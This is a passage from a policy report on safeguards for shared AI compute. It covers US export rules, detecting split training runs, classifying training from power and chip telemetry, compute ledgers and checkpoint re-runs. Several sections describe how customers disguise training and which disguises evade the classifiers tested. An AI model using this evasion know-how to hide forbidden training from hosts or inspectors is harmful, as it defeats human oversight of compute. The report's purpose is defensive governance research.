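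BIS maintains that part of the restriction dates from 2023. It says the wording from that year always covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including one that used most of a data centre remotely, and that companies that broke this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and the claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice.

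The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate exports, which ordinarily include a chip under American jurisdiction being shipped from Taiwan to Johor. BIS has a weaker claim to authority over a chip that has been in Johor for two years, when only the customer has changed. A sharing programme can avoid most of this dispute over authority because it doesn't need export law to impose its checks. The host can write them into the contract and refuse to open an account for anyone who won't sign.

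### An exemption for one kind of work

A data centre may exceed the threshold without a licence if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system. Recommender systems rank or suggest products, services or content, such as the next video on a social media site. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and it may not generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

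This is effectively an approved-workload rule, because the same customer may use the same chips for one job and not for another. A sharing programme could adopt a similar rule with medical imaging or weather forecasting as the permitted use. The word "exclusively" would help, because running even one chatbot on the machines would break the terms, and nobody would have to argue about how much other use to allow.

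Limits on what customers may run are hard to enforce. A report to BIS records only what the customer has promised. Detecting training on the chips would not by itself show a breach, because recommender systems also need training. The host would have to establish what kind of model the customer was training, which it can't learn from customer verification. An honest, fully identified company could start with recommender systems and later move some of its chips to a language model.

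### Finding work that a customer has split up

The November rule counts linked data centres together, but it does not add up what a customer rents from unconnected hosts. Seferis and Fist call deliberately splitting work among such hosts "compute structuring", after breaking a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. A developer might run the parts of a job one after another, or run them at the same time in different places and exchange updates. It might also try to disguise training as another kind of work.

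To detect this, Seferis and Fist would have hosts keep several kinds of record:

- the hardware that each customer reserved, and for how long
- the data that moved between servers, and in and out of the data centre
- energy use and, where available, readings of how busy the chips were
- the customer's verified identity

Hosts would send records of large jobs to one another or to a central body, identifying each customer by a number instead of a legal name. They would not need to see the customer's code or data.

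A program would classify jobs by total computation, speed and traffic between servers. If a job exceeded set thresholds on all three, or if the customer had declared it as training, the program would label it "training". If it exceeded only one or two, the program would label it "potentially training". The program would then add up each customer's jobs with either label, combining jobs that ran in sequence, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If the total computation or the combined speed was too high, someone would inspect the customer.

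The threshold for a single job has to be well below the limit for the whole run. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for the run, Seferis and Fist suggest sorting jobs by whether they exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. They use the speed limit to deal with developers who split their work into even smaller jobs. A developer could stay below the speed limit only by spreading the run over three years or more, by which time the frontier would have advanced. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the speed limit is equivalent to about 2,700 H100s running continuously at 40% utilisation.

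Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on a real cloud company's records. One of their better arguments is that a developer can disguise training only by adding activity. Fake internet traffic can make training look like a public chatbot, but the computation that training requires still shows up in the totals.

They concede that the method would fail if developers could train parts of a frontier model almost independently and join them at the end, because little traffic would connect the jobs. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut traffic about 500-fold, but used only four servers of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters. They doubt that the technique would work at the frontier, where they expect even a thousandfold reduction would leave enough traffic to detect.

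False identities are a more immediate problem. The program groups jobs by customer, so two front companies with the same owner will look like separate customers until someone discovers the connection. Detecting split work therefore depends on the initial ownership check.

It would also be more burdensome at the sizes that matter for shared compute. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. Many more can host a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training. A programme enforcing that limit with the same hundredfold margin would have to examine jobs of 10²² FLOP or more. Sixteen H100s reach that in about eighteen days, so the programme would flag a lot of ordinary university work.

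### When the customer is a government

In a sharing programme, the host's customer may be a national research council that gives universities, companies and ministries access to the chips. The council can verify a doctoral student in Lilongwe far more easily than a host in Norway can, because it can call the student's department.

The two layers of the November rule suggest a workable division, in which the research council verifies its users and the host checks how it does so. Each user gets a separately metered account, and the host can ask for the evidence behind a random sample of accounts. If the council won't provide it, the host can withhold those users' chips until it does. The host doesn't need a full list of names, which a government might reasonably refuse to give to a foreign company. Customer numbers would be enough for routine records, as in Seferis and Fist's method, if the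 council had to reveal the name behind a number when the host had grounds to ask.

The American rule would also apply directly to some recipients. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti among the embargoed countries. A programme for developing states might want to reach countries like these. Most of the law firms describe the restricted customers as companies, but Jones Day refers to entities, which would include a ministry. A host that wants to lend 1,000 H100s to the Congolese government should therefore ask BIS before ordering the chips.

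Malawi is not on the list, but its users could still trigger the rule. If its research council put 800 of its chips into a joint project with a Chinese company to train a Chichewa language model, the host might need a licence, even if every user were a Malawian academic. An allocation of 64 H100s, at about 1 million TPP, could not reach the threshold by itself.

All these arrangements assume the recipient government wants to keep to the terms. If it doesn't, identity checks offer little protection, because the government issues the passports and keeps the company register. It can set up a dozen apparently independent laboratories, vouch for them all with genuine documents, and have them work on one military project.

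A host can prepare for this by treating the whole country as a single customer. It would count all the accounts against one limit and look for traffic between them, even if the research council says they are independent. The meter and the network equipment are in the host's building, where the recipient cannot alter their records. If the government is dishonest, the host can therefore enforce a cap on total computation much more reliably than a rule about who may use the chips.

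Suspending access is technically easy but politically hard. If clinics and a military laboratory share an allocation, the host can't suspend all of it without hurting patients. Separate accounts for public services would let the host shut off the research chips while the clinics keep running. The clinics' chips would need a strict cap, though, because the government could otherwise move its military project onto them.

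Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. A supplier that decides alone could use an accusation as a pretext for cutting off access over an unrelated dispute, which is the kind of coercion Dennis and colleagues warn about. An international panel would be fairer but slower, and training could continue while it deliberated. The programme could let the host freeze an account on its own evidence for, say, thirty days. Access would then resume unless the panel had confirmed the breach.

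According to The Vanguard USA, the US Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. It could then take stronger measures, either restricting imports from them or adding parties to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Few donors could make such threats, and a small state that faced them might decide that free computing power was not worth the risk.

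## Telling training from other work by its physical traces

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job chips are running from outside signals, such as power draw and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data. A host would need it to enforce an inference-only allocation. It would also help with the scheme Seferis and Fist propose for catching split training runs, since a customer who can disguise training as other work can evade part of that scheme. Until 2026, most tests of workload classification used customers who weren't trying to hide anything.

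### Why training looks different

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model to compute the model's predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, it uses those results to adjust the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation and energy as running inference on it.

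The optimiser update involves little arithmetic. The chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update does more than the other parts to make training recognisable.

When many chips train one model, they all compute at the same time, then all exchange corrections to the model while their power draw falls. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users send requests at irregular times and the mix of requests keeps changing.

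Some inference does resemble training, though. A chatbot first reads the user's prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). Decode mostly keeps the memory busy, while prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does. A host therefore can't identify training just by looking for chips that are working hard. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did for every byte it moved. About 35% fell within the range they had measured for training. To distinguish these from training, they needed to look at how the chip's activity changed over time.

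### What a host can already see

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six of the companies to learn what data they record. The companies already collect much of the data they would need to classify workloads, because they use it to bill customers and keep their machines working.

| Signal | Does the host have it? | Can the customer change it? |
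|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some hosts do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and settings | No | Not relevant |

Heim and colleagues would first use billing records to filter out the vast majority of jobs by size. For the rest, the host would ask customers to declare what they are running. It would then compare each declaration with the signals and investigate when the two don't match or the classification is uncertain.

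A frontier training run in 2024 was expected to stand out by using tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. A smaller run on shared compute has fewer of these features. A thirty-day job on 128 chips could be training or a government translation service with steady demand.

Heim and colleagues also cite earlier classifiers that reached about 95% accuracy on labelled records of computing jobs. They doubt this is good enough, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and because even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

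### Reading the chips' own counters

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much a host could learn from telemetry, the readings from a chip's built-in monitoring. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would depend on telling training from inference. The researchers read nine counters once a second, covering how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server.

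The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they disguised as other work. Another 352 were inference runs, with models of up to 671 billion parameters. The remaining 185 were other workloads, including video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation.

The researchers then cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and computed 166 features of each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They fed these features to a random forest, a program that builds hundreds of decision trees from labelled examples and classifies new ones by a vote among the trees. It labelled 98.2% of all windows correctly, identifying 98.9% of training windows and mislabelling 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

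These figures cover nearly the whole collection, including disguised runs, but the program had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguise. To test it against a customer who kept inventing new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds devising disguises that beat the current program and then retraining it on them. Before any retraining, some disguises evaded the program completely. After retraining on examples of a disguise, it caught every run of that kind.

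A real host's program would also face disguises that were not in its training examples. The researchers simulated this by leaving out each of their twenty families of disguise in turn. The program still detected at least 90% of the disguised training in fifteen families, but only about 43% in the hardest one. In that family, the evader had studied the internals of an earlier version of the program, so a host has good reason to keep its own version secret.

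Detection was better when several chips worked together, at 99.6% or more for every disguise that used more than one. This is encouraging for a supplier worried about large runs, which need many chips. However, Rahman and Tajdari tested nothing larger than a single server with eight GPUs. They also left out services that many users share at once, such as a busy national chatbot.

A host could learn more by comparing the counters with a separate meter. For 49 of the jobs, the researchers also measured the whole computer's power at the wall socket. With ordinary work, the computer drew about 70 to 80 watts more than the GPU's reported power. With some disguised jobs, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise made the rest of the computer work harder.

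### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They recorded the current about ten million times a second, in five-second traces.

Their ordinary collection has 930 traces. They ran seventeen published language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, in four ways (inference and three kinds of training) and recorded each combination ten times. They added ten recordings each of 25 states with no AI work, including an idle chip. A random forest first classified each trace as AI work or not, and then classified the AI work as training or inference. When tested on models left out of its training data, it sorted 97% of traces correctly into the three groups. Most of the useful signal lay at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading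 in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

They then made 680 more traces, using four disguises on each of the seventeen models. When the program learned from three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. In the hardest case it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. The researchers then added a rule that looks for the brief dip left by an optimiser update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it caused a few on recordings they had held back.

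I think this is the better of the two results for disguised training, but it comes from one chip. Its inference workloads are also rather artificial. The models only processed batches of text and never generated answers, so the collection contains no decode, the text-generation phase that takes up much of a chatbot's time.

Disguising training also slowed it by between 28% and 69% in the four models for which they report speeds, so the same run would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as much chip time. On 1,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 41 to 95 days instead of 29. The largest run that those chips could complete in a year would fall from 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to between 3.8 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴. A size limit is therefore stricter for a customer who is hiding something, since the host also counts the wasted time against the allocation. The slowdown would do little to deter small jobs, because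 a fine-tuning job that normally takes eighteen minutes would still take an hour at most.

### How many alarms would be false

Accuracy figures can be misleading about how many alarms would be false, because forbidden jobs are probably rare. Suppose a host runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden training and 990 involve no training. Suppose also that Rahman and Tajdari's rates for 30-second windows apply to whole jobs. The program would flag about 10 forbidden jobs and about 30 innocent ones, since 3.06% of 990 is 30. Three out of four alarms would be false, although the program is right 98% of the time in tests.

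| The 1,000 jobs | Forbidden jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are forbidden jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forbidden, 990 without training | 10 | 30 | 1 in 4 |
| The same, with the hardest disguise | 4 | 30 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 forbidden, 100 permitted training, 890 without training | 10 | 126 | 1 in 14 |

In the last row, most of the alarms are correct about the type of job, but the customer was allowed to run it.

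The host can manage 40 alarms if it responds to each by asking the customer a question. Shutting down a service at each alarm would be intolerable, because the host would cut off 30 innocent users to stop 10 guilty ones. The host can reduce false alarms by applying the size filter first. If 950 of the 990 innocent jobs are too small to matter, the program would examine only 40 innocent jobs and wrongly flag about one. This works best with a high size threshold, because under a limit as low as the treaty draft's, more ordinary jobs would be large enough to need examining.

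Long jobs also give the host many chances to check for training. A job that runs for a day contains 2,880 30-second windows. An innocent job would have about 88 of them flagged by mistake, so a host that acted on any single flag would accuse everyone. A training job would have about 2,850 flagged, and even one using the disguise that is hardest to detect would have more than 1,200. If the host acted only when more than a tenth of the windows were flagged, it would catch nearly every forbidden job and accuse almost nobody.

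That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they often won't be. If a medical chatbot looks like training, it will look like training all day, and the host will make the same mistake 2,880 times.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from an H200. The version trained to resist disguise labelled every window of prefill as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill windows, but it completely missed one kind of hidden training that the first caught. Kimpson sampled the current less often and ran a different model, so this isn't a clean test of the original work. It does show that a host could get similar errors if it applied a downloaded classifier to its own customers without further testing.

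Repeated measurement helps when a disguise works only some of the time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter at the entrance to a whole data centre. Their method looks for the regular pattern in power use that appears when many chips alternate between computing and communicating. With no disguise, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of non-training runs. If the 288 five-minute periods in a day had been independent, almost no run would have escaped, so some runs evidently stayed hard to detect all day.

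### Checking for approved work instead

A programme that allows only a short list of jobs could check whether a chip is doing one of them, instead of trying to recognise training. Kimpson recorded the electrical current of an H200 while it did declared work and built a model from the recordings. His monitor raises an alarm when the current doesn't fit that model. It needs no examples of forbidden training, so nobody has to guess how a customer might hide it.

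He collected 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idle time. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Most of those 8.8 hours were idle, however, and less than half an hour was inference. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 114 an hour in a data centre with 1,000 separately monitored chips, so the host would have to combine the results from many chips before acting. Kimpson also used only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test the disguise that was hardest to detect in the other two experiments.

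The monitor depends on a complete and honest recording of the approved work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time in the test. Such a monitor would be useless, but an inspector would notice the problem. If the operator managed to train a model during the recording, however, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work known to be forbidden.

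Recordings also go out of date. In a rougher test, a check against a recording from one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A ministry that runs one translation model could manage to make new recordings over several days after each software update, but a university with 200 students trying out different programs could not, because almost everything they ran would be new.

An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor stayed in alarm almost continuously during scientific and other non-AI work, and it also reacted to a training process that threw away every update and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

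### What the word "training" leaves open

Even if the host correctly classifies a customer's workload as training, it still doesn't know how large the run is. A 30-second window looks much the same whether the job lasts an hour or a year. Heim and colleagues treat the amount of computation as a separate question, which they call compute accounting, and the host needs its billing records to answer it.

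A power meter alone would be a poor substitute for those records, because the energy used per operation varies with the data and the number format, among other things. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra computation an operator could hide without drawing suspicious amounts of power. Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, they found that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips work faster in some formats than in others. If an inspector could also re-run the declared work, the figure would fall to about 6% under the most favourable assumptions.

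The label also does little to separate permitted from forbidden training, because both 2026 classifiers put fine-tuning in the same class as other training. A programme that allows fine-tuning but not the training of new models would therefore get alarms for both. It could use the amount of computation to tell them apart, since most fine-tuning needs far less, but a long fine-tuning job can use more than a short training run from scratch.

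The signals don't show a job's purpose either. The American exemption for recommender systems is a slightly easier case, because a recommender can differ from a language model in design as well as purpose, and that difference might affect the signals. Neither of the 2026 classifiers is meant to distinguish recommenders from language models.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model has to generate attempts before it can be trained on them. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. But a chip often generates text at a tenth of its peak speed and trains at around 40%, so generation can take more time than training. At those rates, a job that trains on every attempt would spend about 57% of its chip time on inference. If the developer trained on only a quarter of the attempts, the share would rise to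 84%.

These shares are illustrative, but they show how a host could undercount. A developer may generate attempts on one group of chips and train on another, without meaning to hide anything. A host that labels each chip separately would then record most of the project as inference. If it counted only the "training" chips towards a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the whole project could go well over the limit before the host noticed. The host would do better to count all the computation in a connected job, including inference, though this would also count some ordinary inference services.

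*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Fine-tuning is becoming more powerful, and some systems now gain capability by doing more computation when they answer. A supplier concerned about a model's capabilities, however the model gained them, would then find it less useful to know whether a workload is training or inference.

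None of these experiments used a frontier-scale cluster. The two that tested a training classifier on real hardware used eight chips and one chip, and the data-centre study used simulated power readings. Large runs may well be easier to recognise, because thousands of chips that must exchange corrections every second are hard to conceal. But a large data centre usually runs many jobs at once behind the same meter, and other loads that rise and fall about once a second could also cause false alarms.

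If an allocation is meant only for inference, the host can rely less on labels by restricting the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and outside links fast enough for a chatbot but too slow for a large training run. A group could still train a model on its own. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need about 230 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

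### Who takes the readings

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. There is good reason to believe them in hosted access, because the customer controls the programs it runs, while the host controls the building, the hardware and the software that reads the counters. A customer can alter the readings by changing what the chip does, but it can't replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume this division of control for cloud customers. A host that gave a customer full control of a server's operating system would weaken this division, and would have to rely more on the network equipment and power meters outside the server.

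The supplier also has to trust the host. Heim and colleagues point out that a host has a strong incentive to misreport if it trains AI models in its own data centres or has close financial ties to its customer. A commercial host might also be reluctant to expose its largest client. A sharing programme could deal with this by paying the host directly and letting an outsider inspect its records without warning.

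When the recipient operates the chips, however, its own staff install the software that reads the counters and sends the results to the inspector. They could report invented figures, or record an hour of permitted inference and resend that recording while the chips train a model. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that even an improved classifier would not detect this, because it would be examining the wrong data. The counter method's 98.2% accuracy therefore applies to delivered hardware only if the chips have on-chip reporting that their owner cannot alter.

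*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that need no protected hardware, such as how long a chip takes to solve a fixed problem. But the measurements run on the operator's machine and provide no cryptographic guarantee.

An inspector could bring a probe instead. The operator can't alter its readings without tampering with the probe, but someone has to install it, guard it and probably stay on site. Meters at the building's entrance are easier to protect and need only about two readings a second, but the evidence that they work comes from simulation.

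Recipients may also object to what a probe could reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to reconstruct a model's design and even its parameters. A government that runs its own models might reasonably suspect that a foreign inspector's probe would be used for spying. Slower instruments would presumably reveal less, and the inspector could agree to keep the raw recordings on site.

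Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors facing a powerful state determined to cheat would probably find it difficult to classify chip activity from signals such as power draw. They thought classification could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because the inspectors could then record correctly labeled examples of the actual work.

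## Approving work in advance and checking it afterwards

Inspectors who can read a customer's code don't have to guess from the power draw what the chips are doing. A host can require this access from the start, by having users declare their work before they run it and then checking what they ran. How much this restricts a recipient depends on which workloads the recipient may ask to run.

### From finished models to free use

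The strictest arrangement is model-only access, in which the host runs a finished model and the recipient's staff send it text and receive answers. They cannot program the chips. A health ministry could build a clinic assistant this way and attach its own treatment guidelines to each question. But it could not copy the model or change its parameters, so it could do little about a language the model handles badly.

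The pilot of the American National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) already offers this kind of access alongside chips. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows a sample request for $16,000 worth of OpenAI's GPT-4o over twelve months. The model would answer queries on a data portal with about a million users a month. The applicants expected to need 125 million tokens a month, which looks low for that many people. A single H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model at a tenth of the chip's peak speed could process that many tokens in about two days.

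Nobody can train a model on the host's chips under this arrangement, though a recipient can save the model's answers and use them to train a smaller model elsewhere. The recipient also has to trust the provider not to swap the model or change its filters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, suggests that providers issue verifiable receipts for inference. Providers could use these to prove which model they were running and which safeguards were in place.

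A host can allow more by offering a fixed menu of programs. The recipient picks one, supplies its own data and chooses settings within limits. The menu might include a weather simulator, a program that runs published language models and another that fine-tunes them. The ministry could then adapt a model to Chichewa, but a computer scientist with an idea for a new training method would have to test it elsewhere.

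How much the menu restricts users depends on the bounds on each program. If it included PyTorch, a standard toolkit for AI research, users could write almost any training run with it. Even a narrow fine-tuning program needs a limit on total use, so the host has to keep a running total for each model. Suppose the program accepts at most a billion tokens per job. A job of that size takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model. A user who fed the model produced by each job into the next could reach 10²³ FLOP, the treaty draft's limit for further training of older models, in about 240 jobs, which would take three days with 1,000 H100s.

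With project-by-project approval, users bring their own code and describe their plans, which reviewers accept or reject. A national laboratory could train a language model from scratch this way, but it could not abandon the plan halfway and use the remaining compute hours for something else.

The loosest arrangement lets the recipient run what it likes, as long as it keeps records and opens them to an auditor later. This suits research, which often changes direction. But the auditor may arrive after someone has trained a forbidden model and copied it. With 1,000 H100s at ordinary utilisation, the recipient could finish a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP between audits three months apart. To arrive before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could finish, the auditor would have to come every four weeks, or every five days if the recipient could keep the chips at their 8-bit peak.

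### What public supercomputing centres check

Public supercomputing centres have long experience approving projects. European researchers have applied for shared machines through a common peer review since 2010, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that owns the European machines, already provides a form of hosted shared compute to some users outside the European Union. It lists Armenia, Moldova and Tunisia among the countries whose organisations can apply for free time on machines acquired before 2020.

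EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024) describes how applications are reviewed. After an administrative check, the host judges whether the project will run on its machine. Two independent experts then score it from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan. A project needs at least 3 on each and 10 in total. Successful applicants get a fixed number of hours for a year, promise not to use the results for military purposes, and send a final report within three months of finishing. If they don't report, EuroHPC may disqualify anyone in their research group from future calls.

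None of the three criteria is about whether a project is dangerous. A convincing plan for a more powerful model might score higher, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) invites work on large language models. A sharing programme could use the same procedure, but it would need its own grounds for refusing projects.

At least two reviewers read each three-page proposal to the NAIRR pilot, and they closely examine how much compute it requests. Michael and Middelkoop criticise a sample request for 18,000 hours on machines with four Nvidia A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cited similar work that had taken between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours at a time, but did not show how they got from those figures to the total. A supplier worried about hidden training could use the same test, since a request for far more compute than the described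 work needs is an early warning.

The checks are lighter once the work starts. LUMI (2026), a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, limits users to the purpose for which it granted them access. Each project leader is responsible for having members' identities vetted and must report on progress if LUMI asks. LUMI can suspend an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach. It may also access users' files for reasons such as security, backups and fixing faults, but its examples don't include checking that the work matches the plan.

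LUMI's rules on military work have changed. The terms from LUMI (2021) required an exclusive focus on civil applications, but the 2026 terms no longer contain that phrase. An annex on export restrictions from LUMI (2026) makes the operator responsible for inspection and monitoring, and requires it to report suspected export violations to the Finnish foreign ministry. The Italian centre CINECA (2024), which hosts the Leonardo supercomputer, bars any use that the EU's AI Act does not allow and can withdraw access for serious or repeated violations.

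None of these rules describes a routine comparison of users' jobs with their approved plans. For the NAIRR pilot, Michael and Middelkoop mention progress reports and a final report, all written by users. LUMI does monitor how many hours projects use, and its *Resource cut-off policy* (2026) cuts the allocations of large non-industrial projects to 60% if they have used 40% or less of their hours after six months. LUMI does this to spread demand, but the cut also makes it harder to save up hours for one very large run.

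Light checks make sense for academics who want to publish their results and apply again next year, but a government with a secret military project has much more to gain from a false description of its work.

### A ledger for 1,000 chips

To catch a recipient that departs from its approved plans, the host has to account for all the time on its chips. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a checker confirms that the entries are correct, and the data centre then shows that the chip-hours missing from the register are too few for a forbidden run.

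Suppose a recipient has 1,000 H100s for ninety days, or 2.16 million chip-hours, and the terms forbid any training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. An illustrative register might look like this:

| Registered use | Chip-hours | Check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic assistant on 200 chips | 432,000 | Host runs the model itself | 432,000 |
| New language model, 128 chips for 30 days | 92,000 | Re-running samples | 92,000 |
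| University AI projects | 640,000 | Re-running samples | 640,000 |
| Weather simulation on 300 chips | 648,000 | None yet | 0 |
| Idle or under repair | 300,000 | Power meters and repair logs | 300,000 |
| No record | 48,000 | None possible | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,160,000** | | **1,464,000** |

This leaves 696,000 chip-hours unconfirmed. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 702,000 chip-hours, so the recipient would pass by less than 1%. At the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the same run would need 140,000, and the unconfirmed hours would be enough for nearly five such runs. If the host can confirm the weather simulation, only 48,000 hours remain unconfirmed, and the recipient passes under either assumption.

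Unexplained hours have to carry over to the next ledger, because a developer can pause a run, save the parameters and resume months later. If 48,000 hours were unexplained every quarter, the total would reach 144,000 after three quarters.

An entry can also describe a real job but overstate the compute it used. If the language model took only 40,000 chip-hours to train, the laboratory could have spent the other 52,000 on something else, and the host should count them as unexplained. To detect this, the host needs to estimate how efficiently the job could have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists that estimate among the open research problems. It also discusses how to account for compute when a job repeats some of its operations.

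### Repeating a sample of the work

A checker can test an entry by rerunning part of the job. Scher and Thiergart cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 work as a source for this idea. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, so an inspector could later compare it with the developer's account of the training.

In a simple version, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. The developer registers the code, the order of the data and a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing its hash. The checker picks an interval at random, loads the checkpoint from the start of that interval, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

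The checker doesn't need to repeat much of the run. Suppose a run has 1,000 equal intervals and the developer has lied about 50 of them. Sixty random checks would find at least one lie about 95% of the time, using 6% of the original run's compute. If the developer had lied about only ten intervals, the checker would need about 300 checks for similar confidence. Smaller deceptions therefore take more checks to find, but they also free up less computing time.

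A match doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else during that interval, so the checker also has to time the steps and compare them with the register. An exact match may be impossible, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Chatbots' output also varies because they usually pick each word partly at random. The host would have to record those random choices or accept approximate matches, which could let some cheating go undetected. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

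They consider it an unsolved problem to detect code and data designed to fool a re-run. The checker also has to look at the training data, because neither a successful re-run nor the power draw shows what a job is for.

### Signed software and encrypted memory

Re-running finds violations after they happen, but a host can also check software as it loads. In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of what software it is running. The chip signs a hash of the software with a secret key that it holds. A checker with the matching public key can verify the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved program. A related feature, secure boot, prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software.

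On hosted chips, the host already controls what loads, so attestation is mainly useful to outsiders, such as a supplier who could use it to confirm that the host is enforcing the menu of approved workloads. Attestation works well for a fixed program with fixed bounds, but much less well for a general toolkit. A signed statement that covers only PyTorch will be the same for a student exercise and a forbidden training run, so it has to cover the user's code and settings too.

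Confidential computing keeps data in a secure area while a program uses it, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Nvidia offers this on some of its GPUs. Scher and Thiergart describe how two countries could use it to test a model. Both countries would approve the code, the secure area would run only that code, and neither country would see the other's sensitive data. A host could use the same method to count the operations in a ministry's job without reading any patient records.

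This depends on the host approving the code first. If it rents out encrypted machines and lets customers load whatever they like, it will know less about their work than it would with ordinary machines.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Someone who extracts a chip's key can use it to sign false statements. Hosted access makes extracting the key harder because the recipient never handles the chip.

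### Who may see the secrets

Whoever re-runs a job normally sees its code, data and model, which may include medical records or valuable research that the recipient needs to protect. A detailed register could also reveal the host's secrets to inspectors, such as its other customers' work and how it has set up its machines.

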